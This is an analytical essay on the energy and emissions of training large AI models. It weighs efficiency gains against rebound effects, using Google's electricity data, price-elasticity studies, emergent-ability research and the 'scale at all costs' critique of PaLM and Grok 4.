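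The most important evidence is Google's electricity use. Patterson and colleagues measured the energy used by all the company's machine-learning chips and their servers, plus the ordinary processors that ran finished models, during one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Each time, machine learning used 10–15% of Google's energy, although it accounted for 70–80% of the floating-point operations. The energy figure covers research and development as well as finished products.

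However, Google's total energy use was increasing, so a steady share means that machine learning's consumption was increasing at about the same rate. The range is also wide enough that machine learning's share could have grown by half, from 10% to 15%, without leaving it. Patterson and colleagues add that budgets may have helped to keep the share stable, which would make that stability partly a result of how much Google chose to spend.

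Patterson and colleagues also cite a study which found that the energy use of the world's data centres rose by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while their computing capacity rose by 550%. Energy per unit of capacity therefore fell about sixfold. One cause was the move from companies' own server rooms to cloud data centres, which keep their machines busier. Only 15–20% of workloads had moved by 2021, so Patterson and colleagues expected more savings as others followed.

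### Electricity use since the forecast

Google's electricity consumption rose by more than 140% between 2021 and 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth*. This exceeded the highest projection in a 2023 paper by Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam. He estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together added about twice New York City's annual consumption between 2022 and 2025.

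The Google total includes everything the company runs, but it still helps in judging how machine learning's energy use changed. If that use had stayed level while the total grew 2.4-fold, machine learning's share would have fallen from 10–15% to about 4–6%. That is hard to believe, because Google spent those years adding language models to its main products. If the share had stayed the same, machine learning would have used 2.4 times as much energy as in 2021.

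Data centres' electricity use has also begun to grow faster worldwide. *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, April 2026) reports that data centres used about 485 million MWh in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that this will double to a billion MWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, November 2026). AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the projected increase. The projection implies growth of about 16% a year, compared with less than 1% a year between 2010 and 2018.

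Efficiency has kept improving. Axios reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon highlighted better energy efficiency in their latest sustainability reports. Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, told Axios that the company wants to reduce "the intensity of each unit of growth". A company can meet that goal every year while its total energy consumption rises.

None of these totals can refute the forecast outright, because Patterson and colleagues predicted emissions from training, not electricity use or emissions from all of AI. Their forecast was also for "this decade", so it has until about 2030 to come true.

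Emissions have not levelled off. In its 2024 environmental report, Google said its emissions had risen 48% since 2019, mainly because of the energy used by its data centres. Morand and colleagues recalculated the training footprints of models released since 2019 as if the carbon intensity of electricity had fallen by 25% every year, and the footprints still rose. Training energy for the largest models has grown roughly threefold a year, so even with that fall in carbon intensity, emissions would more than double each year.

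Individual training runs have also grown since the forecast. If the April weeks were typical, machine learning at Google used 1.5–2.3 million MWh in 2020, and training accounted for 40% of that, or 0.6–0.9 million MWh. Training GPT-3 used at most about 0.2% as much energy as all of Google's training that year. Training Grok 4 used an estimated 310,000 MWh, or between a third and a half as much.

The leading developers already use specialised chips and efficient data centres, and many of them train sparse models. Patterson and colleagues would therefore have a weak defence on energy if they replied that their forecast depended on everyone adopting the best practices. The developers have been less consistent about clean electricity, as the gas turbines assumed for Grok 4 suggest.

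A shortage of electricity, rather than efficiency, could still stop growth before 2030. *Limits to AI Growth* (2025), which models the industry's expansion as a set of feedback loops, lists such a shortage among the barriers to further scaling. If developers ran out of power, emissions could level off as forecast, even though the reasoning behind the forecast would be wrong.

Past alarms about computing and energy give reason for caution. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, reject the forecast but acknowledge a point made by the energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, that analysts during the dot-com boom of the early 2000s wrongly predicted a surge in electricity use, partly because they overlooked efficiency gains in data centres. The IEA's figure for 2030 is also a projection and could prove too high, though the increase up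 to 2025 has already happened.

### How a rebound works

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption. A better engine made each unit of work cheaper, so people found more work for engines to do.

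Economists measure the effect by comparing the saving that occurs with the saving engineers would expect if use stayed the same:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) describes a simulation in which every sector of an economy became 5% more energy-efficient. Energy use fell by 3.5% in the short run, a rebound of 30%, and by 2.5% in the long run, a rebound of 50%. A study of Spain found a long-run rebound of 87%. Efficiency still saved energy in all these cases, though less than expected. If the rebound exceeds 100%, energy use rises, which is the Jevons paradox.

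Applied to GPT-3 and PaLM, the formula gives a rebound of about 360%, because the expected saving was about 850 MWh but energy use rose by 2,200 MWh. This assumes that efficiency caused the whole eightfold growth in compute. If Google would have trained PaLM on the older chips anyway, the same energy figures give a rebound of zero and a saving of 6,900 MWh.

The size of a rebound depends on how strongly people respond to price. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) names two conditions for a direct rebound: an efficiency gain and elastic demand for computation. Price elasticity is the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that a new chip halves the energy of each operation, and that the price of computation halves with it:

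| Price elasticity | Use afterwards | Energy afterwards | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.04 times | 0.52 times | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 41% |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times | 183% |

Energy use rises only when the elasticity is above one, but a rebound can wipe out most of the saving at lower values.

The price of training often doesn't fall in proportion to the energy it uses. Electricity made up about 5–13% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. A change that halved the electricity and nothing else, such as running the same chips at lower power, would have cut the cost by only 3–6%. That would have given xAI little reason to train a larger model, so most of the energy saving would have remained. A chip that does twice the work at the same price and power also halves the hardware cost for a given amount of training. Most of the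 improvement between GPT-3 and PaLM was of this kind, which makes a rebound more plausible than if Google had only lowered its electricity bill.

### The argument that efficiency feeds growth

Luccioni and colleagues answer Patterson and colleagues directly. They argue that an efficient model does not imply lower consumption overall, and that the opposite is "highly plausible". They distinguish several routes:

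- In a direct rebound, cheaper computation leads people to use more of it.
- In an indirect rebound, the gain increases the use of something else. AI features in phones, for example, can persuade people to replace a phone that still works.
- In an economy-wide rebound, a technology changes how whole industries operate. They expect the largest effects from technologies with very broad uses, such as electricity and the steam engine, and note that some economists place AI in this group.

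Luccioni and colleagues' main evidence for a direct rebound in AI is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though each generation is more efficient. They also note that data centres' average PUE has fallen while their energy use has risen. Ordinary growth in demand would explain both facts as well as a rebound would. They acknowledge that economy-wide effects have always been hard to estimate, and they call for more detailed data from companies.

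*Limits to AI Growth* describes a different mechanism, in which larger models perform better and so attract investment that pays for still larger ones. Growth continues until the industry meets a barrier such as high cost or a shortage of power. Efficiency gains then push the barrier back and let growth resume for a while. On this account, developers would want larger models even without efficiency gains, but they would have had to stop sooner. PaLM fits this account fairly well, since Google already wanted a very large model and faster chips let it finish one in about two months.

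Morand and colleagues use the term "producer rebound" for cases where developers respond to efficiency gains by building larger models. They count Google as an example because machine learning held a steady 10–15% share of the company's energy use while the total was rising. Patterson and colleagues took the same figures as proof that efficiency was keeping growth under control. A steady share means only that machine learning's energy use grew about as fast as the rest of Google's. Deciding between the two readings would also require knowing how fast it would have grown with less efficient chips.

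### Prices and the demand for AI

AI has become much cheaper for its users, so if demand is elastic, there should be signs of it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Over three years, they tracked the cost per question of the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Costs fell 16–19-fold a year for mathematics and 7–10-fold for games.

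Energy per task has probably not fallen 13-fold a year, because price also includes profit. The price of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Losing that premium lowers the price without saving any electricity. Weak demand can also lower prices without saving electricity. In *The AI boom has a new complication*, Phillips (2026) questioned the strength of demand for computing because token prices had fallen sharply that year.

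Estimates of the price decline also vary widely with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier results ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. That is far slower than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold, partly because they followed only the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu followed the whole market. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed Zhu's annual rate by about two-thirds.

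Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because with reasoning models the number of tokens used grew faster than the price per token fell. A Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) summary of a talk by the economist Andrey Fradkin similarly reports that the average price people paid, weighted by use, stayed fairly flat even as the price of a given level of intelligence fell. Customers seem to have used much of the gain to get better answers instead of lower bills.

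Longer reasoning appears to offset the efficiency gains within each task, but this does not prove a rebound. Developers may have lengthened the reasoning because cheaper tokens made it affordable, or because they found that it worked and would have used it at the old prices too.

Two studies measured the response to price and reached very different results. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate short-run elasticities just above one and see "limited scope" for the Jevons paradox. If energy per unit of use fell in step with price, an elasticity of one would leave total energy use unchanged. Efficiency gains would then not increase consumption much, but they would not reduce it either, which would count against Patterson and colleagues' forecast.

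*State of AI* (2026) examines usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. It finds that models priced 10% lower are used only 0.5–0.7% more. If cutting a model's price had the same effect, there would be almost no rebound. But the study compares different models, and expensive models tend to be better. Their quality attracts customers whom a high price would otherwise drive away, so the comparison probably understates how much price matters.

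Neither study can capture uses that take years to develop, such as new products built around a cheaper model, so the long-run elasticity could be higher. Both also measure what customers do with finished models, but developers deciding how large a model to train could respond more or less strongly to cheaper computation.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

If new chips do twice as much work for the same price and power, a developer with a fixed chip budget buys the same number and trains with twice the compute. Its electricity use stays the same, so the rebound is 100%. Energy use rises only if the budget grows or chips draw more power per dollar of their price.

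According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Growth on that scale could raise electricity use several times over if chips did not improve.

The budgets grew partly for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Even before GPT-3, scaling laws predicted better results from more compute, and no company wanted a rival to achieve those results first. Investors may also be paying for demand that has not yet appeared, and that spending would not be a response by customers to cheaper AI. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Axios that the boom could slow if investment keeps outpacing demand.

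Efficiency probably contributed too. If AI had stayed at its 2021 price, fewer people would use it, its makers would earn less, and investors would have less reason to fund larger models. On this view, the budgets exist partly because the cost fell 13-fold each year. Both explanations predict more efficient chips, more spending and more electricity use, so the trends of the past five years cannot show how much each contributed.

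Even a large gain in efficiency is little evidence of what happened to total energy use. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) contrasts Google's 33-fold cut in energy per median Gemini prompt with the company's warning that AI's growing energy demand may make Google's emissions harder to reduce. The total energy used on such prompts would have stayed level only if their number had grown 33-fold in the same year. The energy per prompt doesn't show whether the number of prompts grew by more or less than that.

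### Data that would identify a rebound

To measure a rebound, researchers would need an efficiency gain that happened for reasons unrelated to demand. Software updates are a promising source, since they can make a chip such as Google's TPU v5e more efficient without changing its hardware. If such an update reached some services months before others, and their users paid less as a result, researchers could compare how fast use grew in the two groups. Investment and public interest in AI would affect both groups alike, so the difference would be due to the update.

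To test whether scale cancels a gain in efficiency, researchers would need records of the energy each service used before and after the gain, the price its users paid, and the amount of work it did. Counting tokens would not be enough to measure that work, because a longer answer to the same question would look like extra demand. The records would also have to cover several years, to include new products that companies built because computation had become cheaper.

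Training needs different evidence, because a developer makes only a few large runs and each one is unlike the last. The most useful records would be internal plans that show how a company chose the size of a run, and whether it changed its mind when better chips arrived. The kind of limit it set matters a great deal:

| What the developer fixes in advance | What it does with a more efficient chip | Effect on training energy |
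|---|---|---|
| The quality of the model | Uses the same compute | Falls by the full saving |
| The power supply and length of the run | Uses more compute | Stays the same |
| The budget | Uses more compute if chips do more per dollar | Depends on how much power each dollar of chips draws |

How much electricity the TPU v4 saved depends on how Google chose PaLM's size. If Google would have trained a 540-billion-parameter model on 780 billion tokens whatever the hardware, the chip saved thousands of megawatt-hours. If Google chose the largest model it could train in two months on the chips it had, then with slower chips it would have trained a smaller model, and perhaps used no more electricity.

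Trade restrictions might provide another test of whether efficiency drives growth in computing. Luccioni and colleagues point out that countries cut off from the best chips have to use less efficient ones. If efficiency drives growth, developers in those countries should expand their computing more slowly than their competitors. But export controls also limit how many chips a company can buy, so a researcher would have to separate the effect of worse chips from the effect of fewer chips.

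## The case against scale at all costs, premise by premise

In its 2023 article on PaLM, AlgorithmWatch called it irresponsible of Google to spend its gains in efficiency only on a larger model, and blamed the whole research field, not only the big companies, for assuming that bigger is better. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Training the largest models takes a substantial amount of energy.
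2. Smaller models could have supplied much of the benefit.
3. Developers were free to build those instead.
4. Efficiency gains ought to reduce consumption.

The last is a value judgement. Evidence can support or undermine the others.

### The size of the energy cost

The emissions from training PaLM alone were small by most standards. AlgorithmWatch itself compares the 271 tonnes of CO2 with one and a half flights across the United States by a full passenger jet. Patterson and colleagues estimate that flights to two major machine-learning conferences in 2019 caused 10 to 100 times the emissions of training all the models in their study, including GPT-3.

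GPT-3's tiny share of Microsoft's energy use can look reassuring too, but a share is a poor measure when training runs keep growing. Here are three runs set against the same 10.8 million MWh:

| Final training run | Energy | Share of Microsoft's 2020 consumption |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 1,287 MWh | 0.012% |
| PaLM (2022) | about 3,500 MWh | 0.03% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 310,000 MWh | 2.9% |

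Microsoft's consumption has grown since, so a later total would give Grok 4 a smaller share. But companies' total electricity use grows much more slowly than the energy used by training runs. Google's rose about 25% a year between 2021 and 2025, while the power needed for training doubles every year, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. If training energy grew only that fast, the largest run's share of a total like Google's would rise by 60% a year.

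Judging training by single runs also understates its total energy use. In the weeks that Patterson and colleagues sampled, all of Google's training used 4–6% of the company's energy. AlgorithmWatch similarly complains that Google reported emissions for PaLM's final run but not how many runs it did during development or how much they emitted.

The premise is therefore a weak objection to PaLM's final run but a much stronger one to the trend, because a field that repeatedly triples its training energy will soon use too much to be negligible.

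### What smaller models could do

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) compared performance with model size, memory or training time on six kinds of task, and found that the gains from scale levelled off in each. A 1-gigabyte model was good at outlining organs in medical scans, and a 0.7-gigabyte model was good at finding objects in photographs. On data in tables, decision-tree methods made better predictions than neural networks and trained much faster. They also cite a study of epilepsy surgery in which logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, predicted patients' outcomes as well as deep learning did.

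Most of these tasks are narrow and don't need PaLM. Varoquaux and colleagues say that understanding text takes more than 20 GB of memory, or roughly 10 billion parameters at two bytes each. PaLM would take 1,080 GB. They also report that performance varies as much among language models of similar size as it does between models of different sizes, so data and training methods must matter a great deal.

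That evidence has limits as a criticism of PaLM, a 2022 model. The language scores come from a leaderboard of open models set up in 2023, so small models may do well on it because of methods Google did not have when it trained PaLM. Scores on any test also flatten as they approach the maximum, whether or not the models are still improving. Varoquaux and colleagues also had too few models to estimate the best score at each size, so they fitted their curves to the 75th percentile, which is weak evidence about the best large models.

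The paper takes the moderate position that scale is useful in some cases but gets too much attention from researchers. Its abstract goes further and claims to refute the assumption that scale drives improvements in performance, which is too strong a claim for language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but that growth in compute contributed even more to the overall improvement. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that readers could see the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which wrote better text and seemed to capture concepts that the smaller model did not.

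Later models are better evidence for the critics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3 on the MMLU exam with less training compute, which they attribute to more training text and better filtering. By Meta's calculation, the smaller model took 59 MWh to train, about a twentieth of GPT-3's energy, though newer chips account for part of the difference.

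The smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU shrank about 18-fold between 2022 and 2024, from Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and scored 67.6% in March 2022, to Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which had 3.8 billion. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) reports a 142-fold reduction because it names PaLM, not Chinchilla, as the smallest model to pass that mark in 2022.

Google could not have copied a model from 2024, but it did have GLaM, which had matched GPT-3 with a sixth of the energy. It also trained a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which that version did better than chance while GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not. They suggest that better training data and design changes were responsible, but nobody had tested each difference separately because it would have cost too much. Training the 62-billion-parameter version took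 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. At the full model's energy per operation, it would have used about 400 MWh, a ninth of what the full model used. This version is close to what AlgorithmWatch was asking for, a smaller but still substantial model that benefits from the new methods.

### Abilities reported only in the largest models

The best argument for also training the full PaLM is that it could do things its smaller versions could not. The clearest case is Word in Context, the test of word meanings on which neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance when shown one example. OpenAI suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, because the model reads text in only one direction, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads in both. PaLM kept the one-directional design and still beat chance, with the jump coming between its 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions. A developer who had stopped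 at the smaller size would have missed this ability and might have kept blaming the design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that the answer has L tokens. If the errors are independent, then:

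chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

For a five-token answer, steady improvement in p looks very different under the two scores:

| Probability of getting each token right | Fully correct answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount at each step, while the share of fully correct answers stays low and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but GPT-3 models of different sizes closely followed the predicted pattern on arithmetic. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance.

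Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the sudden abilities researchers had reported there appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, one for matching the answer exactly and one for choosing the right option. On multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which accounts for the probability the model gives each option. They did not rescore PaLM on Word in Context, so whether that example also depends on the choice of score remains unresolved.

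Even if they are right, a smaller model would not necessarily have been just as good. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, "With bigger models, you get better performance." But the argument does undermine the case for training a huge model as a gamble on unknown abilities. If improvement is smooth, a developer can use smaller runs to estimate the gain from a larger one and decide beforehand whether it justifies the energy.

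Other researchers have found jumps that do not disappear. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same collection of text. On MMLU and mathematical word problems, the models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. On MMLU, the researchers found the same threshold when they measured the probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous score. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

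By this account, the abilities are real but depend on how well a model predicts text, not on its size as such. A smaller model can gain the same abilities by training on more text. It would use less energy on every later query, but training it might not save energy, because the extra text takes computation too. In the experiments, models with up to 6 billion parameters that were trained on 500 billion tokens or fewer stayed close to chance on these tests.

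*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, below the threshold, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models on several continuous measures. If that holds up, an abrupt improvement does not by itself show that a model has to be large.

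According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. One of its examples supports the critics, because models became sharply better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. Changing the prompt uses no training energy, but Wei and colleagues found that such prompting helped with mathematical word problems only in models of about 68 billion parameters or more.

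The premise is partly true for 2022. Smaller models could provide much of the benefit, but the larger one did better on some tests, and nobody could have been sure of that without training it.

### One large model in place of many small ones

OpenAI defended GPT-3 by arguing that the energy used to train it would be spread over its many later uses. Patterson and colleagues add that a large model can take on a new task from a few examples, whereas developers have to retrain a smaller one. A single energy-intensive training run might therefore replace many smaller ones.

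A general model has to replace a very large number of small models before it saves training energy. Patterson and colleagues report that a medium-sized Evolved Transformer, a translation model, takes 120 hours to train on Google's TPU v2. At the 208 watts per chip that they measured elsewhere, that is less than 30 kWh including overhead. OpenAI could have trained more than 40,000 such models with the energy it used for GPT-3. The comparison overstates GPT-3's disadvantage, because a small translation model does only one job and the 30 kWh leaves out failed attempts, but it still shows how much reuse is needed. The general model usually needs more energy per query as well.

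A popular chatbot may well pass that test, since millions of people use it for tasks that nobody would have built a separate model for. It is less clear that PaLM did, because Google announced a smaller successor, PaLM 2, in 2023, and outsiders do not know how much the original was used before then.

A large model can also save energy by helping to train smaller ones, which is called distillation. In the simplest version, the large model writes high-quality text and the small one learns from it. In other versions, the small model learns from the probabilities the large one assigns to each token. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way. If so, some of the efficient small models that critics prefer exist only because a company first trained a large one.

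That justifies training some large models, but not all of them, because one teacher model can serve many students. Distillation also uses energy, as generating training data did for Olmo 3. It saves energy overall only if the small model answers enough queries that the large one would otherwise have handled.

### Freedom to choose otherwise

Instead of training PaLM as a dense model with 540 billion parameters, Google could have stopped at 62 billion or continued with sparse designs like GLaM. Chinchilla's method for balancing model size and training data came too late to guide that choice.

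Waiting was another option. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a year's delay would have cut the compute needed to match PaLM by a factor of about 2.8. The halving time is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, so the factor could be anywhere from 64 to 1.5. Some of that progress also depends on large experiments, so the field would have improved more slowly if everyone had waited.

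Competition makes restraint harder. A company that trains a smaller model may lose customers and researchers to a rival, and the rival will use the electricity anyway. Varoquaux and colleagues describe similar pressure within research, where prizes, funding and jobs go to researchers who top the benchmarks. They quote a reviewer who wondered whether the problem a paper addressed would disappear with a larger model and more data, and asked for a demonstration.

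These pressures explain the decision to build PaLM, but they do not show that Google had no choice. They suggest that rules or agreements covering all developers would work better than appeals to one company. The fear of falling behind may also be exaggerated. *Meek Models Shall Inherit The Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson) uses a mathematical model to argue that returns to extra compute shrink so much that even companies whose computing grows exponentially faster than their rivals' will eventually have little advantage. This result assumes that language models only learn to predict the next token from a fixed body of text. Developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the lead from more compute could last longer than the paper predicts.

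### What efficiency gains are for

AlgorithmWatch assumes that a company which learns to train models with less energy should use less energy overall. People do not usually apply that rule elsewhere. Few would object if a hospital with a faster scanner examined more patients instead of switching the machine off early. If a larger model's benefits outweigh its expense and all its harms, including damage to the climate, building it is a reasonable use of the efficiency gain.

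Putting a price on the emissions supports this defence. At a hypothetical $200 per tonne, PaLM's 271 tonnes would have cost Google $54,000. Grok 4's emissions, which Epoch AI estimates at 154,000 tonnes, would have cost about $31 million, or 6% of the run's estimated $490 million cost. A developer that had to pay that price for all its emissions would probably have trained both models anyway. The calculation leaves out local effects such as air pollution and strain on the grid, and it assumes that the price reflects the harm.

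The critics have a better reply, based on the companies' own promises. Varoquaux and colleagues note that Microsoft and Google announced in 2024 that they would miss sustainability targets because of AI's demand for energy. A company that has promised to cut its total emissions cannot keep that promise by reducing the energy per operation, especially if cheaper computation leads people to use more of it. When a company presents efficiency as an environmental achievement, as AlgorithmWatch accuses Google of doing with PaLM, critics can fairly ask whether its energy consumption fell.

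Varoquaux and colleagues make less demanding proposals, and a developer could accept all of them and still train very large models. They plot models by performance and by the computing resources they need, and treat the best results at every level of resources as the state of the art. Researchers can improve on it by using more resources to get a better result, or fewer to get the same result. The first kind of improvement gets most of the headlines, but Varoquaux and colleagues want conferences and reviewers to reward both. They also want every paper to report its energy use and compare its model with a simpler one.

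### Decisions that would test the label

Developers do invest in efficiency, because chips and electricity cost money. According to Varoquaux and colleagues, OpenAI advertised GPT-4o mini as "advancing cost-efficient intelligence", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed measuring progress in tokens per dollar per watt.

For a while, the leading models even shrank, which would not have happened if companies had pursued size regardless of cost. Erdil puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, but GPT-4o at about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion. The last two are guesses based on how fast the companies served the models and what they charged, and the GPT-4o figure could be off by a factor of two. Erdil mainly attributes the shrinking to ChatGPT's popularity, which made answering queries a large expense and gave companies reason to train smaller models for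 longer.

But smaller models did not mean less training. Meta kept the same 70 billion parameters between Llama 2 and Llama 3 and increased the training compute. Spending on efficiency is also compatible with the charge, because a company that wants the largest possible run has every reason to get more computation from each chip. Decisions in which size and restraint pull in different directions are more informative:

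| Decision | Supports the label | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| How large to make a run | Use all the available chips, whatever smaller runs suggest | Set a target for quality and stop on reaching it |
| What to do when a smaller model is nearly as good | Train the larger one anyway | Release the smaller one and cancel the larger run |
| How to power the run | Take whatever supply is ready first | Wait for a cleaner supply |
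| What to do with an efficiency gain | Spend all of it on more compute | Let total electricity use fall |

The public record is mixed. Google used 7.7 times as much energy to train PaLM as to train GLaM, which supports the label "scale at all costs", but it trained PaLM at a site with relatively clean electricity, which counts against the label. xAI's training run for Grok 4 was the largest known and, if Epoch AI's assumption is right, was powered by gas turbines. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a smaller scale and got similar performance, but so much compute goes into experiments that a smaller final run need not mean less energy use overall.

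The runs that a company cancels or postpones would be the best evidence of restraint, but outsiders rarely hear about them. For PaLM, it would help to know how Google justified going from 62 billion parameters to 540 billion. If Google weighed the expected improvement against roughly 3,100 MWh of extra electricity, "at all costs" is inaccurate, even if the decision was wrong.
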